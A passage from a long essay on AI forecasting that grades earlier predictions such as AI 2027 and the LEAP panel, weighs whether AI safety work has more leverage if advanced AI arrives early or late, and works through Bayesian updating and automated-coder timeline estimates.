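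Respondents also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of how dangerous its models were in cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. These three forecasts average about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but the low figure for weapons was a meaningful mistake. Many respondents doubted that models would soon give non-experts real help with such weapons, the danger for which Anthropic and OpenAI both activated new safeguards that year.

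Some people also gave 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, about 81% of these contained the result, almost exactly as good calibration requires. On revenue, only 58% did. These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because everyone's intervals for a question are judged against the same outcome, so one surprising year could make a well-calibrated crowd look badly calibrated.

### Grading *AI 2027*

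Kokotajlo and colleagues included many numbers in *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, so that they could check it later. Under the method the AI Futures Project describes, forecasters write a detailed story, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If they are, the forecasters estimate how fast events are moving compared with the story, and lengthen or shorten the rest of the forecast's timeline to match.

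A pace of 100% means a quantity is on schedule. If it reaches some level after 12 months in the story but takes 18 in reality, the pace is 67%. By this simple calculation, OpenAI's valuation moved at about a third of the story's pace, since it took six months instead of two to reach $500 billion.

In February 2026 the project graded 15 such predictions. Seven concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule. To keep these seven from dominating the result, the project averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories. This gave a range of 58% to 66% and a headline figure of about 65%. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The project's reason for its choice was decent, since it is much less sure what abilities a given amount of computing power will produce than how much computing power companies will have. But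 the 65% figure still depends partly on a judgement about which predictions matter most.

The individual results varied a lot:

- SWE-bench Verified was far behind. The story had it at 85% by the middle of 2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the forecasting model, but at only 66% of the pace on the graph the project had originally published, which contained an error.
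- AI was speeding up research less than predicted, mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the story began.

If progress continued at 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. January 2027 was 21 months away at publication, and 21 months of the story's progress would take about 32 months at that pace (21 divided by 0.65). The project expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which would push these dates later.

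When the forecasters graded the story again later in 2026, they put the pace of progress at roughly 70–90% of the story's. They had removed some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two gradings don't measure quite the same things. AI's contribution to research was still well behind the story, but it may have caught up since. METR's October assessment of Anthropic implies that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.8, and *AI 2027* has a factor of 1.9 by the end of 2026. The comparison is rough because METR's range was wide.

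A pace below 100% also does not necessarily mean the forecasts failed, because the forecasters' medians were later than 2027 and they expected that events would probably move more slowly than in the story.

The larger mistakes were about politics and public opinion. The forecasters' biggest error was expecting far more public concern about AI than their chosen survey shows. They also expected China to merge its leading AI projects by the middle of 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another (Nardo, 2026, *Forecasting alpha is running out*). Among American companies, the leader was at most two months ahead, instead of the predicted three to nine.

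Before *AI 2027* was published, the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the models behind it and forecast slower progress. Its median date was 2032 for a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that can do any coding task as well as the best engineer at a leading company, but much faster and more cheaply. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to slow progress. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved towards this view during 2025, then away from it in early 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update*, published in April 2026, brought the company's own date forward to 2031. Neither forecast can be confirmed yet, because nobody has announced a superhuman coder.

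FutureSearch changed its mind partly because real events had started to resemble those in *AI 2027*, where a model becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic reported the same thing about Mythos, which found thousands of serious flaws in operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave only about 40 organizations access to the model.

Other matches are looser. In the story, the government's growing role leads to employees who sympathize with AI safety being sidelined. In reality, the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge blocked the decision. FutureSearch counts this as a parallel, while Nardo thinks the story's political forecasts have done worse than its technical ones. Both readings are possible because a story contains hundreds of details and no rule for deciding which ones count,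 which FutureSearch admits makes it hard to score. The numerical grading is more trustworthy.

### The LEAP panel

LEAP, the panel behind the 2050 forecast for AGI, avoids this problem by deciding in advance how to settle most of its questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. The panel started in June 2025, receives new questions every month, and should run for three years. For many quantities, participants estimate the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles.

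Murphy and colleagues found that about 49% of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and 51% comes from disagreement between experts. A reader who sees only the spread of the experts' median forecasts therefore misses about half of the uncertainty.

Some questions depend on the panel's own later opinion. One asks what share of panellists will say in 2030 that AI progress has been slow, moderate or rapid. Experts expected 23% to choose "rapid", a scenario in which AI can outdo the best human minds and workers. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress and corrected it after readers objected. The two differ because someone could be certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", and therefore that most of the panel will not.

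Few of LEAP's questions have been resolved, but early signs suggest that AI is progressing faster than the panel forecast. In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. METR published its result for Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed. The increase from 1.5 hours to just over three was already about 84% of what experts had expected over more than eight months.

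The experts' forecast implied a doubling time of about seven months, although METR's measurements had shown horizons doubling about every four months. Continuing the four-month trend from 1.5 hours would have given more than six hours by the end of December. As in the 2022 tournament, extending the trend seems to have been more accurate than the forecasters' predictions. But records jump when a company releases a strong model, so a difference of a few weeks can make any forecast look badly wrong.

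In February 2026, the panel also forecast when AI would beat superforecasters on a benchmark of forecasting questions (Good Judgment, *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, 2026). The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that five months later the institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters. AI could match them well before it beats them, so these forecasts could still turn out right, but the later ones look doubtful.

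The panel has raised its forecasts of AI's importance since it began. Over nine months, the average forecast for 2040, on a ten-level scale, rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. These figures cover only the 264 people who answered both times, so changes in membership can't explain the rise. Most of them changed their forecast by one level or less, but about 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one.

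### The Millennium Prize question

LEAP also produced the 2025 forecast on the Millennium Prize problems, on which experts disagreed widely. LEAP asked experts whether AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" one of them. Help would count as substantial only if most of a panel of five specialists agreed that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Between August and September 2025, the median expert gave this a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025).

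Six of the problems were open at the time of the survey. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns fluid flow, and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert had given such an event a 20% chance of happening within five years, and it seems to have happened twice within fifteen months.

The forecasters' explanations show where they went wrong. Many of those who gave low probabilities noted that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. Others thought that the remaining problems needed creative leaps that current kinds of AI couldn't make. Those who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. Hassabis was roughly right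 about the date, although the solution came from OpenAI. Company leaders' forecasts are not always this accurate. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025.

People who gave a very low probability for 2027 will probably still score well. LEAP relies on the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, to confirm a solution. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, so a solution from September 2026 can't qualify before late 2028. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2% for 2027 because of these rules, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. Even the 2030 question could resolve as "no", because the Clay Institute took seven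 years to recognize the one earlier solution.

Mayland's forecast was good by either standard. But a planner who read only the 2% might have concluded that AI was far from being able to do this kind of mathematics. A similar Metaculus question, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), requires AI to work independently and a journal to publish the proof. The median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. Anyone who uses such forecasts for planning needs to know whether they predict when AI will have the ability or when formal requirements such as publication will be met.

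### Which kinds of question go wrong

Forecasters have done best when they predicted benchmark results only a year ahead and took recent trends seriously. The 2022 tournament's three-year forecasts were much too low. Besides looking further ahead, the tournament's participants made their predictions before ChatGPT came out, while the AI Digest's respondents followed AI closely and had already seen two years of rapid progress.

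AI revenue has grown faster than even bullish forecasters expected, and in 2025 customers were paying for AI at nearly twice the rate that a group with short timelines had forecast. This complicates Dwarkesh Patel's remark, quoted by Epoch AI, that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. The survey's results on public opinion do fit the remark.

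Effects that depend on what voters and governments do have been the hardest to predict, and the errors have not all been in the same direction. Forecasters expected too much public concern and too much centralization in China. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay was also weak on these effects. They are hard to predict partly because nobody has a series of measurements showing how governments respond to dangerous AI, whereas benchmarks provide a score for every new model.

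Nardo thinks this weakness will become more important, because politics, the economy and culture will increasingly determine what happens with AI. Planners can't use trend lines to predict whether the US and China will negotiate, or how the public will react to a serious accident. Nardo also notes that the AI Futures Project's models leave out political responses. A developer can reasonably use recent trends to decide when to start work on a safeguard, but there is much less evidence to support a plan that depends on a public outcry by 2028.

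### From one year to ten

The 2022 tournament offers the most direct evidence on whether short-term forecasting accuracy is related to views about long-run risk. The institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100, and found correlations close to zero. The most accurate quarter of participants didn't hold noticeably different views from the least accurate quarter, so consulting the best short-term forecasters can't settle the argument about long-run risk.

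The institute compared forecasters' short-term accuracy with their opinions about 2100, because nobody will know for a long time whose opinions were right. The result therefore doesn't show that short-term skill is useless for long-term forecasts. Many of the 38 questions also had little to do with AI.

The AI Digest survey has a similar result. People who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate, and the later group's slight advantage could easily be chance. Even a large difference might have been weak evidence about whose timelines were right. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, for example, disagree about timelines mainly because they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so a correct forecast of next year's FrontierMath score is compatible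 with both views.

Small errors in growth rates also compound. Suppose a forecaster expected AI revenue to triple every year, but it instead grew 4.8-fold each year, as it did in 2025. The forecast would be too low by a factor of 1.6 after one year, about 4 after three years and 110 after ten. No company could keep growing that fast for a decade, so a long-range forecast also has to predict when the trend will end, whereas a one-year forecast doesn't.

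An error in the growth rate affects forecast dates less than forecast quantities. If a milestone required a thousandfold increase, the slower rate would reach it in 6.3 years and the faster one in 4.4. The dates differ by only about two years, even though the same error can make a forecast quantity look absurd after ten years. This is somewhat reassuring for people who forecast timelines by extending trends, but they need to know what level the milestone requires, and nobody knows that for time horizons.

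LEAP's panel of forecasters may not have corrected for their earlier mistakes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* compares the panel's low median forecasts for several benchmarks with the underestimates from 2022. But the panel disagreed widely, and the institute hopes to find out which members were most accurate and what else they believe.

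The next large set of questions from the 2022 tournament will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The 2030 answers will let the institute test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years have different views about the long run, which it couldn't determine from the 38 early answers.

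## Whether effort counts for more if AI arrives early

A forecaster's record helps a planner judge how likely AI is to arrive at a given date, but not how much good a grant or a year of work would do if it did. Delaney points out that this second quantity, called leverage, has received far less attention than the first. Greenblatt and others think leverage is highest if AI arrives early, because few people will have prepared and the danger will be greater. In a January 2026 note for Forethought, MacAskill and Taylor made rough estimates for part of this argument and found it less certain than it sounds.

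### What the saved future is worth

The value of work to prevent an AI takeover is how much it reduces the risk multiplied by the value of the future without a takeover. Removing 2 percentage points of risk from a future worth 0.2 adds 0.004, and so does removing 1 point from a future worth 0.4. The argument that early arrival is riskier, and so leaves more risk to remove, addresses only the reduction in risk and not the value of the future.

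Other work improves the future if there is no takeover, for example by making it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, the newsletter version of the note, combines the two kinds of work in one formula:

gain = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P* is the probability of avoiding takeover. *K* is the value of the future if takeover is avoided, on a scale where 0 is as bad as a takeover and 1 is the best achievable future. The subscript 0 means without the extra work, and 1 means with it.

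MacAskill and Taylor estimated *K*₀ for three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research: the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and that humanity reaches such a future only if four things go right. Each probability in the table is conditional on no AI takeover and on everything in the rows above having gone right.

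| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe, such as a major war or engineered pandemic | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough powerful people have good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
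| People reflect well on their values and can compromise | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product, as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| Product, multiplied afresh | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's published figure for 2045, 0.14, is too low, because the four factors multiply to 0.157. Correcting it leaves the order of the dates the same, but makes the future saved in 2035 worth 75% more than the one saved in 2045, rather than 93% more as published.

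Taylor's estimates of the future's value are roughly four times MacAskill's, mainly because Taylor is much more optimistic about people's values. This difference doesn't affect the choice between dates, which depends only on the ratios within each person's estimates. Both give 2035 the highest value.

The first row shows why neither extreme does as well. A country has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead is so large that it could dominate the rest. For 2027, Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining this advantage, with a 50% risk that power would then end up in very few hands. Taylor gives the United States an 85% chance, with a 22% risk of a coup if it gains the advantage. The total risk is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.85 × 0.22, or about 24%, which leaves the 76% in the table. In Taylor's estimates for 2045, the American coup risk is down to 7%, but China's chance of gaining the advantage is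 up to 50%. MacAskill and Taylor say they hadn't appreciated how much China's growing chances would count against late arrival.

### The break-even

Suppose a researcher could remove *a* points of risk by preparing for AI to arrive in 2027, or *b* points by preparing for it to arrive in 2035. With Taylor's published figures, preparing for 2027 does more good if 0.21*a* is greater than 0.27*b*, so *a* has to be at least 29% larger than *b*. With MacAskill's figures, *a* has to be at least 54% larger. The unrounded products give 31% and 56%. None of these percentages reflects how likely each date is.

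Nearly all of this hurdle comes from the rows about values and reflection. If those rows were the same for 2027 and 2035, early work would have to remove only about 4% more risk by Taylor's estimates, or 6% more by MacAskill's. Those rows are also the least well supported. Taylor calls the numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about the last row.

MacAskill and Taylor warn that with a slightly different model, or on a different day, they could easily have found that early arrival leads to the most valuable futures. Before the exercise, they had expected late arrival to lead to the most valuable futures. They think the main lesson is that planners have to consider the value of the future at all, and that seems right. The 29% and 54% are too unstable to use as thresholds for choosing a project.

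### Work, money and better futures

Using the break-even also requires an estimate of how much risk people could remove at each date, which MacAskill and Taylor don't provide. They do give reasons why people might be able to remove more risk, or less, if AI arrives later. The field will have had longer to grow, and a slower takeoff would give people more time to use AI systems for safety work while those systems are still under control. But governments and other funders would also have had longer to act, so the best opportunities might be gone.

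Their conclusions depend on what someone has to offer:

- Direct work against takeover has the most leverage if AI arrives towards the early end of the next two to ten years, provided the people doing it know the field well and can start now.
- Money for the same purpose has more leverage nearer 2035, because new organisations need time to hire and train people before they can spend it well.
- Work on improving the future if there is no takeover probably has the most leverage if AI takes more than ten years. They tentatively suggest planning for 2045.

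The third conclusion follows from the second half of the formula. If the chance of avoiding takeover were 60% with early arrival and 80% with late arrival, the same improvement would be worth a third more in the late case. These percentages are invented, but MacAskill and Taylor expect the chance to be higher if AI arrives later. On the other hand, current models learn from human writing, which may make them unusually easy to align, and a later technology might not have that advantage.

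They are less sure whether people could achieve the same improvement later. Many AI safety researchers now work at the leading companies or know people who do, and they might not have that access to a government project or a Chinese one. If late arrival halved what they could achieve, early work would again count for more in the invented example, by 0.6 to 0.4.

Delaney includes two considerations that MacAskill and Taylor's estimates leave out, and both favour later dates. Many people in the field are young and will have much more influence in ten years. The Trump administration may also be unusually unwilling to regulate AI, in which case advocates might do better under a later one. Delaney still leans towards early dates overall. Combined with MacAskill and Taylor's point about access to companies, the point about the Trump administration suggests that influence over companies may be near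 its peak while influence over American regulation may be near its lowest.

### Can money still help if AI arrives early?

Recent spending partly tests the claim that money has less leverage if AI arrives early. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion this year (*We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026), and it approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. So a large funder can increase its spending much faster than one might have guessed, though it is too early to know what the extra money will achieve.

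Coefficient Giving says the main limit on its impact is now staff time. In May its staff wrote in *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend or invest tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and check the projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year.

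That post is a job advertisement, so its writers had a reason to stress the shortage. One commenter objected that five well-known organisations could each use another $10 million. Someone on Coefficient Giving's side replied that such organisations might want money from other funders, or might be waiting for a review that staff don't have time to do. The commenter's examples suggest that some useful grants are still unfunded, but the examples total only $50 million. Nobody in the exchange showed how to spend tens of billions well by the end of 2027.

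Some of the largest sums will also arrive late. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price when the company went public. Many of its employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Much of this money may go to other causes, such as global health. But if AI automates its own research by the end of 2027, grantmakers would have only months to use even the part meant for AI safety.

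MacAskill and Taylor's advice to funders therefore looks right for donors whose money will arrive later and in very large amounts, but it is less convincing for someone with $1 million available today. Coefficient Giving argues that money is worth more now than in two years, because organisations need time to expand. Even donors planning for 2035 have a reason to fund some of that growth now.

### What other people will do

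Leverage also depends on how much everyone else will do. Cotton-Barratt modelled this in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), when most people thought AI was decades away. Cotton-Barratt called arrival within 20 years "soon" and arrival in the following 50 years "later", so MacAskill and Taylor's first two dates both count as "soon".

Under the model's assumption of logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds about the same chance of success, so going from 10 researchers to 20 would help as much as going from 100 to 200. The value of a little extra work is therefore inversely proportional to the total effort the problem will receive, and one more researcher adds ten times as much to a team of 10 as to a team of 100.

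Cotton-Barratt asked a few researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving soon with AI arriving later. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later problem would receive 10 times as much effort in total. Multiplying these estimates gives 3.3, which implies that extra work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as extra work on later arrival.

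A second version assumes that present work attracts future work, so adding 1% to all the work so far also adds 1% to the work at every later date. This version depends on how much work people have already done, and the median answer was that the later problem had received three times as much. The ratio becomes 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which favours the later problem.

The first version fits a researcher whose results nobody will build on, and the second fits someone founding a field. Cotton-Barratt says most work is somewhere in between. Individual answers also varied widely, with estimates of how much more effort the later problem would receive ranging from 1.4 to 30 times. With the other inputs held at their medians, moving from the lowest of these estimates to the highest changes the first version's answer from about 0.5 to about 10.

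Effort has grown unusually fast since MacAskill and Taylor wrote. Forethought cites estimates that membership of effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work, grew by 10–20% a year in the late 2010s, and that the money committed to it grew by about 24% a year until 2021, excluding the failed cryptocurrency company FTX. By contrast, totals in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Some grants may be counted twice and two funders have no figure for 2025, but spending seems to have roughly tripled in a year. If returns are logarithmic, an extra dollar does about a third as much good after spending triples. Funders, at least, therefore neglect early arrival less than they did in January.

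### Dividing a budget

Here is an invented example of how a funder could use estimates of leverage. Suppose AI has a 20% chance of arriving early, a 40% chance of arriving at a middle date and a 40% chance of arriving late. Suppose also that, compared with the late scenario, the same increase in effort does twice as much good in the early scenario and 1.3 times as much in the middle one.

With logarithmic returns, spending *x* on a scenario with probability *p* and leverage *L* has an expected value of *pL* × ln *x*, and the next dollar adds *pL*/*x*. If the next dollar added more in one scenario than in another, the funder could gain by moving money to it. The best division makes *pL*/*x* equal across scenarios, so each scenario's share is proportional to its probability times its leverage.

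| Scenario | Probability | Leverage | Product | Best share | Best share if early leverage is 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.2 | 2 | 0.40 | 30% | 52% |
| Middle | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 39% | 27% |
| Late | 0.4 | 1 | 0.40 | 30% | 21% |

If returns were constant, so that the millionth dollar did as much good as the first, the funder should put everything into the scenario with the highest product. That is the middle scenario unless early leverage exceeds 2.6, in which case it is the early one. Much of the disagreement over whether to specialise or spread effort is about how quickly returns diminish.

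The probabilities matter as much as the leverages. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) raised the estimated probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. In the example, raising the early probability from 15% to 30%, with the rest split equally between the other dates, increases the early share from 23% to 43%.

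Three complications could change the answer a lot.

The first is what other funders already spend. The shares describe how the whole field should divide its effort, so a single funder should fill the gaps. If others are already spending $54 million on the early scenario, $27 million on the middle one and $9 million on the late one, a new funder with $10 million should spend all of it on the late scenario, even though its ideal share is no larger than the early one's. This calculation already accounts for neglect, so someone who also raises the early scenario's leverage because few people work on it counts neglect twice.

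Future budgets, by contrast, are a reason to spend more now on early arrival. Suppose the field gets the same budget in each of three periods, and AI arrives at the end of one of them. Only the first budget can help if AI arrives early, while all three can help if it arrives late. If work is equally useful whenever it starts, the field should spend 87% of the first budget on the early scenario, 13% on the middle one and nothing yet on the late one. This example puts numbers on the argument that work on later arrival can wait, which again doesn't apply to slow projects.

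Returns might also follow an S-shaped curve, with little gain at first, then a steep rise, then little again. If a safeguard does nothing until the funder has spent half the budget on it, splitting the money 30/39/30 achieves nothing. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, used a curve like this to work out how quickly funders should spend their capital. They found that funders should spend around 25–35% a year during this decade if the median arrival date is 2030, and roughly 5–15% if it is 2050.

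They also checked when a funder who expects AI soon should save money in case it comes later. Saving was the best plan only occasionally, for example when success was unlikely at first but would become much more likely after a few decades of preparation, and other disasters were unlikely to intervene. Cook (2022) used the same model in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* to estimate what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken timeline. Switching from a medium timeline to a short one improved the result by 40%, and the reverse switch improved it by 20%. Wrongly expecting more time was therefore the worse mistake, though this depends on Cook's best guesses about quantities such as diminishing returns.

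### What could narrow the disagreement

The value of the saved future may not be the main source of disagreement, although most of the numbers in MacAskill and Taylor's note concern it. It changes the comparison between 2027 and 2035 by a factor of about 1.3 to 1.5, whereas estimates of how much effort the later problem would attract differed by a factor of about twenty in Cotton-Barratt's small survey. People also disagree about how much risk present work can remove, which nobody in this debate has measured, and about how quickly returns diminish.

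Data on spending could help with some of this. Manifund lists how much each funder gives, but not which arrival dates the grants are for. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for AI arriving within a few years and others that hedge across dates, but it doesn't divide its published totals between them. A reader of Delaney's essay proposed a table roughly rating each project's leverage for each arrival date. Funders could start by recording when they expect each grant to produce something useful, and later recording when it did. If projects expected to produce results in one year usually take three, they have much less leverage for a 2027 arrival than their funders think.

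Researchers could study diminishing returns by comparing what fast-growing organisations produced before and after they grew, for instance by counting the safeguards that AI companies adopted because of their work. Coefficient Giving is giving Epoch AI $68 million over three years, more than twice what it gave over the previous four, and Epoch AI is roughly tripling its capacity. Redwood Research is getting more than $70 million over two years. If three times the capacity produces nearly three times the results, returns are closer to constant than to logarithmic, and concentrating on one scenario makes more sense.

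Results like these would take a year or two to collect, which is too late for someone deciding what to do about 2027. They also wouldn't show whether a future led by China would be worse, or whether people would reflect well on their values after a slow takeoff. A funder can at least work out the best division of money with and without those judgements, and compare the two.

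## How new evidence should change a forecast and a plan

A funder who has divided a budget between plans for early and late arrival of advanced AI still has to decide what to do when the probabilities change. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues brought their forecast for a superhuman AI researcher forward by a year or more, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. Whether anyone should change their plans in response depends on whether the evidence justifies a shift of that size, and also on what they would lose by changing.

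### How far one observation should move a forecast

A planner can use Bayes' rule to work out how much new evidence should change a forecast. Suppose a planner sees a 30% chance of an early world, where AI automates its own research within three years, and a 70% chance of a late world, where this takes longer. A company then releases a model that can run a week-long research project. The planner thinks this had a 60% chance of happening by now in the early world and a 30% chance in the late one. Out of 100 possible worlds, 30 are early and 18 of those have such a model, while 70 are late and 21 of those have one. That leaves 39 worlds, of which 18 are early, so the probability of the early world rises from 30% to 46%.

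Multiplying odds is a quicker way to update. The odds of the early world started at 3 to 7, and the observation was twice as likely in that world, so the odds become 6 to 7. A second independent observation of the same strength would make them 12 to 7, or 63%. But two benchmark records set by the same model aren't independent, and together they count as closer to one observation than to two.

Only the ratio of the two likelihoods matters, so even an astonishing result shouldn't change the forecast if it was equally likely in both worlds. The absence of a result is also evidence, so if no company had released such a model, the planner should have lowered the probability to 20%.

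In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) revised a forecast because very fast AI progress hadn't happened. Greenblatt had seen fairly good arguments for such progress in 2025, which might have taken METR's 50% time horizon to eight hours by August, but the horizon didn't reach that length. Horizons had doubled about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. This was evidence against the very fast scenario and weaker evidence against a return to the old pace.

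### Revisions a forecaster can see coming

Before seeing the evidence, the planner had a 39% chance of ending up with a 46% probability for the early world and a 61% chance of ending up with 20%. The weighted average is 30%, which is where the planner started. For any evidence, the average of the possible new probabilities, weighted this way, equals the starting one. So someone who expects, on average, to give the early world a higher probability next month already has a reason to give it a higher probability today.

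Anthropic and OpenAI had described how fast they were moving internally months before METR's report. Mowshowitz criticises the reaction to the report because anyone who expected it to confirm those accounts should already have changed their forecast. The AI Futures Project gave such claims a little weight in April, when some company researchers it respects were still predicting automated AI research soon. If nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so some of them expecting it must count slightly in its favour.

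Todd also found that company leaders were only a little too optimistic over 18 months. A forecaster who assumed that their six-month predictions would take six to 18 months to come true would have done pretty well. But Todd worked out this rule afterwards, and nobody knows whether it will hold for the next 18 months.

The principle applies to probabilities and averages, not to medians. Take the earlier example of ten equally likely dates (2028, 2029, 2029, 2030, 2032, 2034, 2037, 2042, 2055 and 2090), with a median of 2033. If 2028 passes without the milestone, nine dates remain and their median is 2034. The forecaster can therefore be 90% sure in advance that the median will slip by a year. A median that drifts later for several years and then jumps earlier may be the result of good updating.

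Adding up the squared changes in a forecaster's probability gives a rough test for overreaction. If the forecaster uses Bayes' rule correctly, the total should average no more than *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting probability. For a forecast that starts at 30%, that limit is 0.21. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60%, back to 30% and up to 60% again has a total of 0.27. That could be bad luck once, but a forecaster who did it on many questions would be reacting too strongly to each piece of news. The test needs probabilities for one fixed event, so it can't be used on a series of medians for different milestones.

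### Three ways to date the automated coder

The AI Futures Project describes its methods in enough detail for others to check them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates when an automated coder will arrive by extrapolating coding uplift, time horizons and revenue.

Coding uplift is how many times faster software engineers at leading AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1x means no help at all, so the project assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is *u* now, the excess doubles every *d* months, and an automated coder needs an uplift of *U*, the wait is

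*d* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20x for an automated coder. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. These estimates imply an automated coder in May 2028. The table shows how the date shifts when one of them changes.

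| Uplift now | Doubling time | Uplift needed | Months to wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 |
| 2x | 10 months | 20x | 42 |

Estimates of the present uplift span most of this range. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4x in an internal survey in April. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research work, so the figure for coding alone is probably higher.

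The doubling time comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys, where reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The amount above 1x grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of two months. The AI Futures Project lengthened this to 3.5 months because the second survey concerned Mythos Preview, which was well above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

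Staff probably exaggerate how much AI helps them. If they always exaggerate the excess by the same factor, the doubling time is still right, because the factor cancels out. But the first survey's figure was a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, and the second's was a geometric mean, so part of the rise could come from the change in method.

The project's full model starts from the same estimates and produces similar results. It also lets the excess double faster as AI takes over more coding tasks, and it allows for changes in computing power, staff numbers and the speed of AI research.

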